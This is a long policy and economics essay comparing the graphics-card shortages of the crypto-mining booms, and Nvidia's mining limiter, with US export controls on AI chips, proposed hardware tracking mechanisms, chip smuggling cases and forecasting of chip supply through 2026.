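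The 25 per cent probably understates how much mining hardware shipped. The customs codes also cover ordinary computers, whose steadier sales dilute any jump in mining machines, and the index counts units, even though a newer machine does far more work than an old one. The median country's imports grew by 43 per cent in 2021, but some of the rise may not have been new production, because miners were shipping used machines out of China after that year's crackdown.

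Komaromi and colleagues give several caveats. They cannot measure mining in the exporting economies, including China. A machine may not stay in the country that imports it, although combining the countries of the European Union or the South American trade bloc Mercosur barely changed the results. They ignored trade in used machines. Their data cover only one boom and bust, in which most countries faced the same shocks, so they treat the results as describing that episode, not a long-run rule. Because the method picks the start month that produces the largest surge, it will tend to find some surge in any country with uneven imports.

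The IMF paper also found that greater volatility in Bitcoin's price went with lower imports, which seems to contradict Yaish and Zohar, whose option argument would predict more demand. The IMF paper assumes that investors dislike risk, and its model deliberately omits the option to switch off. Yaish and Zohar's argument depends on a buyer who can offset the risk by trading coins and bonds, which many small miners can't or don't do. Bitcoin is also volatile in crashes, when demand for new machines is low for other reasons. The customs data therefore don't refute the pricing argument, but they suggest that volatility did not attract miners in practice.

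### Relief for general-purpose chips

Miners who switch to specialised chips stop competing for general ones. At Bitcoin's average price in 2021, its miners received about $42 million of new coins a day, nearly as much as the $50 million a day that Ethereum miners were receiving that September. If Bitcoin miners had still used graphics cards, almost twice as much mining income would have been driving demand for the same short supply of cards. The price of Bitcoin therefore mattered much less to gamers than the price of ether.

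The relief is only partial, because ASICs also need factory capacity. The first ones used old processes that GPU makers had left behind, but by mid-2015 ASIC makers had moved to the 16-nanometre process, the most advanced then available. If ASIC makers and GPU makers want the same production lines, a boom in one product can delay the other, even if miners buy no graphics cards.

### Hardware outside the rules

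A restriction on general-purpose chips may also leave specialised ones untouched. Nvidia's hash-rate limiter applied only to its own gaming cards. The A10, a specialised miner, still ran at full speed, so limiting the cards made it more competitive. It did about twice as much work per watt as an RX 580 did in 2018, and it would have done about four times as much as a similar card running at half speed with the same power draw. If the limiter had held, it would have encouraged some miners to buy ASICs instead, which would have suited Nvidia but would not have helped a government that wanted to reduce mining itself.

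Mining machines can be hard to identify at a border. China has no export code for mining ASICs, so they share codes with other "automatic data processing machines". IMF researchers had to infer which codes to use and look for unusual increases. A customs officer checking a single shipment has much less information. Rules that restrict AI chips also have to deal with custom accelerators, and the rules' definition of a chip determines whether those accelerators are covered.

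### How far the parallel with AI goes

Companies also build ASICs for AI. Google announced its Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, in 2016, and Xie and colleagues treat it and the Bitcoin miner as the two most influential ASICs. The first TPU was mainly a circuit for multiplying matrices, which is most of the work in a neural network. A server with TPUs did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a server with Nvidia's K80 GPUs.

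But an AI chip can't be as specialised as a Bitcoin miner, because AI developers often change the design of their models, while Bitcoin's puzzle has been the same since 2009. Chips take a long time to design and their masks are expensive, so a maker can't simply produce a new chip for each new kind of model. Google dealt with this by building only the most stable part of the work, matrix multiplication, into the chip and leaving the rest to software that it could update often.

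AI is also more like Ethereum mining than Bitcoin mining in its dependence on memory. Xie and colleagues note that most deep learning is limited by how fast data moves in and out of memory, and Google put two banks of memory chips next to the first TPU for this reason. Custom AI chips need the same scarce memory as GPUs, so switching to custom chips would relieve a shortage of GPUs but not a shortage of memory.

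## What the episodes imply for export controls on AI chips

The hash-rate limiter was one company's attempt to steer its chips away from one group of buyers. Since 2022 the United States has similarly tried to steer AI chips away from China through export controls, rules that forbid the sale of listed goods to listed countries or require a licence for it. Members of Congress and some researchers now want part of the enforcement built into the chips.

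### What China may buy in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the export rules, reviews applications to sell chips to China according to two measurements. Total processing performance is the number of calculations a chip does per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, officials judge each application on its merits if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800 for processing performance, and AMD's MI325X both qualify. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not, and BIS presumes that it will refuse applications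 to sell them.

The policy requires the exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to users in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips over a network, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan must first enter the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff.

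A second rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence for chips that it knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million points of processing performance (about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on shipping chips.

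Few licensed chips have reached China. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. The first deliveries under Beijing's own import licences came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. She added that it was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why.

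AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. That number seems too high given Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would put the price at $4,000 per chip, far too little for an H200. Reuters also reported that several Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. This is more believable, because ten companies buying that many at $24,000 per chip would account for the whole $2.4 billion.

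No American law yet requires a chip to verify its location. The Chip Security Act would come closest, and Congress is negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that lawmakers had moved it and two other export-control measures into that bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. One of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

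The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic visits by auditors, so the department could satisfy the law without changing any chips. Rehman, who admits to having no legal training, objects that owners who know when an inspector is coming can move chips back before the visit.

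### How the limits moved

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing performance and one on the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs, the A100 and H100, exceeded both. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but nearly the same processing speed.

A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test, and the A800 and H800 needed licences too. BIS said the new rules closed loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The rules also covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card with a list price of $1,599, because its performance score of about 5,300 was above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia then released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D.

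Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres, with only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance but faster memory. Running a finished AI model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the H20 was much better at this than one would expect from its processing performance. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20. It relented that summer, and Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. The January 2026 rule sets ceilings on both memory bandwidth and processing performance.

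Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of other rules that BIS issued in the meantime, during the last weeks of the Biden administration and the first weeks of Trump's second term. One of them, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026.

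### Reduced, locked and reporting chips

These rules and proposals restrict chips in three ways, and the mining record bears on each differently. A reduced chip leaves the factory with less capability. A locked chip is capable of more, but firmware or software limits it. A reporting chip works at full speed and sends evidence of where it is or how its owner is using it.

| | Reduced chip | Locked chip | Reporting chip |
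|---|---|---|---|
| In the mining years | Mining-only cards without display outputs | The hash-rate limiter | None, although one former employee said Nvidia could see card use through GeForce Experience |
| For AI | A800, H800, H20 | Proposed licences and caps on computation | Proposed location checks |
| If it fails | Buyers find that the weaker chip is good enough | The owner gets the full chip | The authorities lose track of the chip |

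A maker can also sell the same silicon design as a reduced chip by permanently disabling part of it in the factory. How well this restricts the chip depends on whether the owner could ever restore the missing capability.

Limits built into the hardware held up well in the mining years. AMD's gaming cards of 2020 and 2021 had a narrow connection to memory, and no software could make them good at mining. The weakness of such limits is that buyers can use more chips. Two cards at half speed mine as well as one at full speed, because each attempt at the puzzle is independent. Training a large AI model is harder to split up because the chips must exchange results constantly, so a limit on link speed slows training more than it would slow mining. Running many small copies of a finished model is much closer to mining.

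The maker of a reduced chip also has a reason to design right up to the export limit, as Nvidia legally did with the A800, the RTX 4090 D and the H20. Miners judged cards by hash rate per dollar, regardless of their intended use, and AI companies can likewise look for performance that the official score doesn't measure.

The record of Nvidia's mining limiter is most relevant to locked chips. The limiter was partly bypassed within months and fully bypassed on most models after 15 months. A lock on AI chips would face a different problem, because export controls mostly aim to block users rather than a task. Ethereum mining was easy to recognise, but Chinese and American companies train their models with the same matrix multiplications, so the arithmetic a chip performs doesn't show who owns it.

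A lock that checks for permission avoids this problem, because the chip does not need to detect what it is computing. It could also limit the damage from a mistake like Nvidia's accidental driver release. If a licence covered only a fixed amount of computing, one that the issuer granted by mistake would run out. But honest owners would also depend on the issuer to renew their licences.

Owners have less to gain from disabling a chip's location reports than miners had from bypassing Nvidia's mining limiter. Bypassing the limiter earned a miner more money the same day, but disabling location reports doesn't make a chip faster. A missing report can also be evidence of tampering, whereas Nvidia had no way of knowing which of its cards were mining at full speed. That evidence only helps if someone follows up, and inspectors would have to visit some honest owners too, because chips also break or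 lose their connections for innocent reasons.

Like the limiter, a new lock or reporting function would not affect chips that buyers already own. AI chips already abroad should become less important as newer models replace them, probably faster than graphics cards did.

### What engineers have proposed

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function that reports on, verifies or restricts the use of a chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers four groups of these mechanisms, drawing on an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. The first would let a developer prove how much computing a training run used without revealing the model. The second would verify which chips are connected to each other, or limit how many can be. The third, location verification, would let owners show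 that their chips had not gone to a forbidden country. The fourth, offline licensing, would make a chip stop working without a valid cryptographic permit.

A server can check a chip's location by sending it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key, and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away, less than half the distance to mainland China. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, because a busy network can delay the reply from a nearby chip. The check also assumes that the hardware is secure enough to keep the key inside the chip.

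O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that a determined owner, possibly with a government's help, can attack the chip physically. They also note that reports meant to reassure a regulator could leak trade secrets or help a government watch its citizens. The mechanisms have to work with many different chips and networks, and adding them to commercial products takes years. The researchers present their work as a set of options that policymakers may decide not to use.

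Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. The most mature ones depend little on the chip itself. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari knows of no study of how often tests based on power use would raise false alarms.

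Software can also infer what a customer is doing, though this is harder than what the hash-rate limiter had to do. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, when nobody was trying to fool them. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms at scale. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are secret training runs, and the classifier is wrong about one job in twenty of either kind. It would flag 95 of the secret runs and 495 innocent jobs.

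Mechanisms inside the chip are further off. Ansari describes one design that puts thousands of small security blocks on the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a per cent of an H100's transistors. Another design uses a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure and might slow the chip down. The cheapest option uses the performance counters that GPUs already have. Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, because engineers designed those counters to find faults, not to resist tampering.

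None of these mechanisms exists as a working product. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature. Work that began in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, would finish between late 2031 and 2034. For most of the mining years, the chips miners wanted were less than three years old. Because a mechanism would take this long to spread, its designers have to plan for AI systems that nobody can describe yet.

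Today's GPUs provide little reliable evidence of how they are being used. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that a person who controls the computer around a GPU can reset or forge its usage counters, and that Nvidia does not claim its security features can withstand advanced physical attacks. They propose using timing instead, with a method borrowed from proof of work. A checker sends the GPU a fresh puzzle and measures how long the answer takes. If the GPU is busy with something else, or the owner has passed the puzzle to a different machine, the response time should differ from what the checker expects. Another test checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory.

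Like Bitcoin's puzzle, this would work even when the checker trusts neither the GPU nor its owner. But the tests use power and interrupt useful work, and Monfared and colleagues describe the results as rough indicators, not proof.

Ansari argues that the aim should be hardware on which tampering leaves a trace, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because no chip can resist every attack by a state. The limiter neither stopped owners from bypassing it nor left evidence that they had.

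### Why AI chips may be easier to control

AI chips are easier to inspect than mining cards were, because there are far fewer of them and they sit together in large buildings. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023, though production has grown since then. A cluster at the new threshold for remote access, 760 H200s, fills about 95 servers of eight chips each, which an inspector could count in a day. Supplying Ethereum's network at its peak would have taken about 18 million graphics cards, many of them in bedrooms and garages, and nobody could have inspected them all.

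Buyers of AI chips are also easier to identify than buyers of graphics cards, since a shop selling an RTX 3080 knew at most the customer's name. An applicant for an export licence has to name the recipient and describe its security, and AsiaOne reported that Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies.

AI chips also depend more on their maker. A data centre needs suitable servers, cooling, fast networks and regular software updates, and Nvidia can refuse to help a customer it suspects of smuggling. Cutting off support does not stop a working cluster, but the owner might struggle to run the newest models or repair broken parts, which would reduce the value of smuggled chips.

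The biggest difference between the mining limits and export controls is legal. Unlocking an RTX 3060 at most broke the terms of a software licence, and mining software companies advertised their workarounds openly. Sending restricted AI chips to China without an export licence is a crime under US law. Large companies with American business have much more to lose than a hobbyist with two cards, so a workaround could not spread in the same way. But American courts cannot reach the final user in China, so the law acts on the intermediaries, and how much it deters them depends on their chance of being caught.

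### Where the resemblance is close

The rewards for evasion are high in both cases, and probably higher with AI chips. A miner who couldn't unlock a limited card could still mine with it at half speed or sell it to a gamer, but a Chinese company that can't get a restricted chip gets none of its value, so it should be willing to pay a large premium. The high prices of AI chips also make smuggling easier. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200s costs about $600,000, as much as 860 RTX 3080s at list price, so a smuggler can move the same value in far fewer boxes.

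Intermediaries matter as much as they did in the mining booms, when Nvidia sold through so many other companies that it could not say who its customers were. US lawmakers have examined Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, more closely than any other case. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) summarises reporting on the company by The New York Times and others. Three weeks after the United States barred sales to companies based in China, wherever they operated, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a newly formed Singapore company. Four days later, in November 2023, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence because Megaspeed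 was, on paper, a Singapore business.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire suggests that one of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist. American rules did not forbid selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. Investigators have not yet established how many chips Megaspeed diverted, or what Nvidia knew. Even so, the case resembles what happened in shops in 2018, when limits on the first buyer did little to restrict resale.

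Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). In his written testimony, he denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and said that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

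The admission is good evidence that diversion happens, since Huang had strong reason to play it down, but it does not show how many chips are diverted. McGuire reports that senators asked repeatedly how many had gone to Megaspeed and got no clear answer, and that Huang said he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. In 2018 he had also called sales to miners hard to estimate, although Nvidia's staff in China had estimated them. Congress has more power to get answers than analysts do, and AI chips pass through fewer hands than the chips sold to miners did, so a reasonable count of diverted chips may still emerge.

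Huang's statement also mentions Fleet Intelligence, a technology Nvidia has deployed to help detect smuggling, but doesn't explain how it works. If owners have to install it themselves, Nvidia will mostly get information about owners who acquired their chips legally.

Nvidia's incentives are mixed, as they were in 2021. It could turn miners away then without losing sales, because gamers would buy every card it made. As long as AI chips are scarce, it also loses little in the short run by turning away Chinese buyers, because someone else will take the chips. Even so, Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House in September to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). They are presumably worried about the years when chips are no longer scarce and Chinese customers have got used to other suppliers.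 Such a seller has good reason to obey the letter of a rule but little reason to look for ways its customers might be breaking it.

The government has mixed motives too. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. A firm that wants to restrict its own product can decide by itself how hard to try, but export controls need several agencies and companies to keep trying at the same time, for longer than one mining boom.

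AI chips and gaming cards are also both general-purpose. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have connected large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs to train AI models, against the company's terms of service, because this was cheaper or avoided export controls. For this reason the export rules came to cover the RTX 4090, which made the card harder for Chinese gamers to get. Raising the performance limit would have spared them but let AI companies buy the card in bulk. Nvidia faced much the same choice with miners and used a limiter that recognised one task, but that solution is not available here. However, a limit based on processing performance applies to custom AI accelerators as well as GPUs, whereas Nvidia's limiter did not affect the specialised machines that miners could buy instead.

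Finally, restrictions move activity as well as reducing it. After China's crackdown on mining in 2021, much of it probably moved abroad. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Chinese demand appeared in Southeast Asian data centres. Checking the chips' locations would have missed part of this, because a company in Shanghai can rent chips that never leave Malaysia. The November rule deals with rented chips through licences, and it depends on data centres knowing who their customers are.

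### Should the restriction go inside the chip?

The main argument for building enforcement into chips is that export controls now depend on assumptions nobody can check. Ansari lists these as the buyer using the chip as promised, the chip not passing through a third country, and nobody renting it out to a forbidden user. McGuire draws a related lesson from Megaspeed, that leaving enforcement to private companies is risky.

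Supporters also think that better checks would allow looser rules. O'Gara and colleagues predicted in 2025 that if Washington worried about smuggling through third countries, it might extend its controls to them, and that reliable location reports could make this unnecessary. The November rule extended the controls to five countries. A law-abiding data centre operator in Malaysia now needs a licence that it might have avoided if its chips could prove where they were. This is a strong argument for location checks in particular, because the chips' owner benefits when the checks work, whereas the mining limiter helped gamers only indirectly and miners not at all.

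Opponents worry first about security. In a company blog post in August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that an off switch or hidden access in a chip would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia a few days earlier to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The objection is strongest against a remote off switch. When the limiter failed, cards mined faster and nobody was hurt, but an attacker who took over an off switch could disable computers in hospitals and banks. A location report is much less dangerous because an attacker could at most learn or fake where a chip is, though that still matters to an army or a company with secret projects.

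There is less dispute about whether location checks are practical than the industry's opposition suggests. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, the congressman behind the Chip Security Act, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. But a tracker that works may still fail against an owner who tries to defeat it, as Nvidia's mining limiter did after working at launch.

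Another objection to the controls is that American companies lose sales. Huang told a podcast in April that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also argued in testimony in December that the country is best served when the world builds its AI systems on American technology. Recent sales suggest that American controls are only part of the obstacle. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, but Beijing then limited imports to reduce its dependence on American chips, although Chinese companies wanted more computing power. Opponents of the controls can reply that four years of American restrictions helped to convince Beijing that it needed its own chips. Both arguments may be right, and the trade figures can't separate the effects of the two governments'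 policies.

One worry is that customers will turn to Chinese chips, including customers outside China who don't want an American device reporting on them. The mining years give this some support. Miners who could not get desktop cards without a mining limit switched within weeks to laptops, AMD cards and specialised machines. But those products were already on sale, and Nvidia could do nothing about them. The United States has some influence over how quickly Chinese alternatives appear, because Chinese factories need foreign equipment to make advanced chips. The MATCH Act, which Congress may pass in the same defence bill, would ban exports to China of a whole class of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. If it works, buyers who dislike reporting chips will have fewer alternatives than miners had in 2021.

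## Why supply came late and overshot, and what that means for forecasting

Export controls limit who may buy AI chips, but the number available depends on orders that designers placed months or years earlier, when they had to guess what customers would want. In the mining booms of 2017–18 and 2020–22 they guessed too low and then too high, so shops ran out of graphics cards while miners were buying and had too many once the miners stopped.

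### From order to shop shelf

Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories, so they cannot raise output on their own when demand rises. They order wafers, the silicon discs on which a foundry prints chips, and an advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the factory. If other companies' orders have filled the production lines, Nvidia and AMD must also wait for space before production starts.

Each finished GPU then needs memory chips and a package, which protects the GPU and connects it to a circuit board. Makers of phones, PCs and game consoles compete for much of the same packaging and memory capacity, so extra GPUs may have to wait for memory. Board makers take a few more weeks to assemble and test the cards, and shipping them by sea from Asia to America or Europe takes about a month.

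A card that Nvidia orders when the price of ether starts to rise reaches shops about half a year later. New factories take years to build. In March 2018 Huang said supply was nowhere near demand, and by November Nvidia had too many cards.

### How a short boom leaves a long glut

In this example with invented numbers, gamers buy 100 graphics cards a month, and an order takes six months to reach the shops. Then a coin boom begins, and miners want another 50 cards a month for exactly six months.

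Shops are now 50 cards short every month. They don't expect any supplier to deliver in full, so they order the missing 50 from each of two board makers and plan to cancel whichever order is slower. Both board makers pass their orders on to the chip designer, which cannot see that half of the extra orders are duplicates and orders 200 GPUs a month from the foundry.

| Months | Demand per month | GPUs ordered per month | Cards arriving per month | Unsold cards at the end |
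|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 150 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 7–12 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 600 |
| 13–18 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In month 7 the coin price collapses, just as the first extra cards arrive. The designer stops ordering at once, but six months of orders are already in production. By the end of month 12 the shops hold 600 unsold cards, or six months of normal sales. Demand never rose by more than half, yet orders to the foundry doubled, stopped and then returned to normal. Supply chain researchers call this amplification of changes in demand the bullwhip effect.

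The glut is roughly the extra monthly orders multiplied by the months of delay, provided the boom lasts at least as long as the delay. Without the duplicate orders, or with a delay of three months instead of six, about 300 cards would be left over.

Some gamers who missed out during the boom will still want a card, but they barely reduce the glut, because the miners who bought cards in their place are now selling about the same number second-hand.

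### The forecasts that missed

According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Q3 FY 2019 Results*, vendors overstocked in 2018 to keep up with the mining boom and were left with too many older cards when coin prices fell. Nvidia had foreseen part of the problem and told investors that August to expect no more revenue from miners.

Nvidia overestimated demand from gamers. Huang said in November, Tech Monitor reported, that the company had known shops held too many cards. It had expected gamers to buy more as prices fell, but sales grew less than it had hoped. Kress said the excess was in mid-range Pascal-generation cards, which included the GTX 1060.

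Nvidia's revenue for August to October was $3.18 billion, slightly below the $3.25 billion it had projected, according to Zacks Investment Research (2018). Electronic Design's *Nvidia Trying to Deal with Oversupply of Graphics Chips* reported that Nvidia then forecast about $2.7 billion for the following quarter, when analysts expected $3.4 billion, and suspended production of some parts so that shops could clear their stock. In January 2019 Nvidia cut that forecast to $2.2 billion, partly blaming weak demand in China.

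The 2022 miss involved more money. On 8 August Nvidia warned that revenue for May to July would be about $6.70 billion, against its forecast of $8.10 billion. Gaming revenue had fallen 44 per cent from the previous quarter. The company also took charges of about $1.3 billion, mainly for stock it no longer expected to sell. About half of that was for parts it had promised to buy but had not yet received. Nvidia's adjusted gross margin fell from 67.1 to 45.9 per cent.

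AMD forecast revenue of $6.7 billion for July to September 2022 but brought in about $5.6 billion. Weak sales of PC processors caused most of the shortfall, but AMD also took about $160 million of charges, mainly for inventory and pricing in its graphics and PC processor businesses.

| Quarter | Nvidia's forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2018 | $3.25 billion | $3.18 billion | −2% |
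| November 2018–January 2019 | $2.70 billion | $2.21 billion | −18% |
| May–July 2022 | $8.10 billion | $6.70 billion | −17% |
| August–October 2026 | $108.0 billion | $115.8 billion | +7% |

Nvidia normally publishes its forecast two or three weeks into the quarter, so the two forecasts that missed badly had only about ten weeks left to predict. The company knew its own shipments but knew much less about how quickly shops were selling the cards.

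Mining was only one cause of each bust. In 2022, pandemic demand was also fading, and Nvidia has never published how much of the fall came from miners.

### What gave earlier warning

Other people in the industry had noticed the change in demand before Nvidia's warning in August 2022. Gordon reported in June that the co-chief executive of Asus, a board maker, had told investors that mining demand for GPUs was slowly declining. In May the head of Corsair, which sells PC parts, predicted that cards would fall below list price by the end of June. The RTX 3080 did not do so on eBay until August, but its average price there had already fallen 44 per cent between January and May. Nvidia's May forecast implied that its total revenue would fall by only about 2 per cent.

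Resale prices were a better measure of demand than sales figures because eBay sellers change their prices every day. A chip maker's revenue depends partly on what shops ordered months earlier, so it can keep rising after customers have lost interest.

The formula for a mined card's price suggests that forecasters should also track who the marginal buyer is, what the chip earns, and whether an announced event, such as the Merge, will end that income.

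The number of chips on order, relative to the number already in use, also matters. If the daily payout is fixed and orders will soon add a quarter to the number of chips mining, each chip's income will fall by a fifth.

| What to track | Ethereum mining, spring 2022 | AI chips, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal buyer | Miners, for the best mining cards | AI labs and the cloud companies that serve them |
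| Income from a chip | About $3.50 a day for an RTX 3080 Ti, and falling | The labs' revenue is rising fast, but nobody publishes income per chip |
| Orders on the way | Shops were filling up with cards | Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies |
| Resale or rental price | RTX 3080 down 44% since January | Data-centre GPU rents rose about 15% in spring 2026 |
| Dated event | The Merge, due within months | None that would end demand everywhere |

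The rental figure comes from Basu and covers only one marketplace, but it fits Kress's statement on NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that cloud GPUs were sold out and customers were fully using older generations too. Falling rents, especially for older chips, would probably be the earliest public sign that supply had caught up.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory now limits the supply of AI chips. Memory makers can use much of the same factory space to make either the fast memory that AI chips need or ordinary memory for phones and PCs. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available capacity, according to a forecast by the market researcher IDC that Android Authority reported on 3 December 2026.

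IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 per cent more in 2026 than a year earlier, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14 per cent. Cheap phones are the worst affected, with IDC expecting makers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, a third of the 533 million they shipped in 2025. NVIDIA also reported in its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* that high memory and system prices had slowed sales of consumer PCs.

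Phone buyers are in much the same position as gamers were in 2021, outbid by others who can earn more from the same part. Miners, though, bought finished cards from the same shops as gamers, whereas AI companies compete with phone buyers for a component. Anyone forecasting phone or PC sales therefore has to forecast AI spending too.

The shortage also affects how to read Nvidia's sales forecasts. In August Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70 per cent for the fiscal year ending in January 2028. Analysts had expected 44 per cent, according to Kyal (2026) in *Nvidia postQ*. Huang said growth would be "a lot higher" if memory were not limited, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says it would be making a whole lot more money*. If that is right, the forecast mostly measures how much memory Nvidia can get. It would be a good guide to sales while the shortage lasts but give little warning of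 a fall in demand, because orders could shrink a long way before Nvidia had any chips left over.

Other shortages could replace memory as the main limit on growth. In November the International Energy Agency (IEA) named chip packaging, power equipment and delays in connecting data centres to the grid as limits, according to a report carried by Asianet Newsable. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA does not expect developers to build them all. Some of these plans are probably duplicates, like a shop's duplicate orders, since a developer who doesn't know which grid will connect it first has good reason to apply to several. If so, adding up announced projects would overstate the demand for chips.

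### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia was slow to add supply in the mining booms, but this time it has signed contracts years ahead. The table compares its supply commitments with its cost of goods sold in the same quarter. The October 2025 figure comes from *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a set of notes on that filing, and the latest figure comes from Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

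| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Cost of goods that quarter | Quarters of supply at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion | $15 billion | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29 billion | 13.4 |

Commitments grew almost eightfold in a year, while the cost of goods roughly doubled. The delivery dates make this gap less alarming as a sign of a glut. Of the $279 billion in commitments in July, only $87 billion was for the fiscal year to January 2028. Nvidia is on course for about $424 billion of revenue in the current fiscal year, and it expects to spend about 28 cents on goods for each dollar of revenue next quarter. At that rate, $87 billion of supplies would support about $310 billion of sales. Revenue would have to fall by more than a quarter from this year's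 level before Nvidia had ordered too much for that year.

The margin of safety is smaller than this suggests. Nvidia says most of the increase between April and July was for memory, so it could end up with too much memory even if its total orders matched its sales. It added another $111 billion of commitments between July and October.

Nvidia is also helping its suppliers expand through agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more capacity to make substrates, the small boards inside chip packages. The new capacity will ease the shortage, but suppliers will still have it if demand falls.

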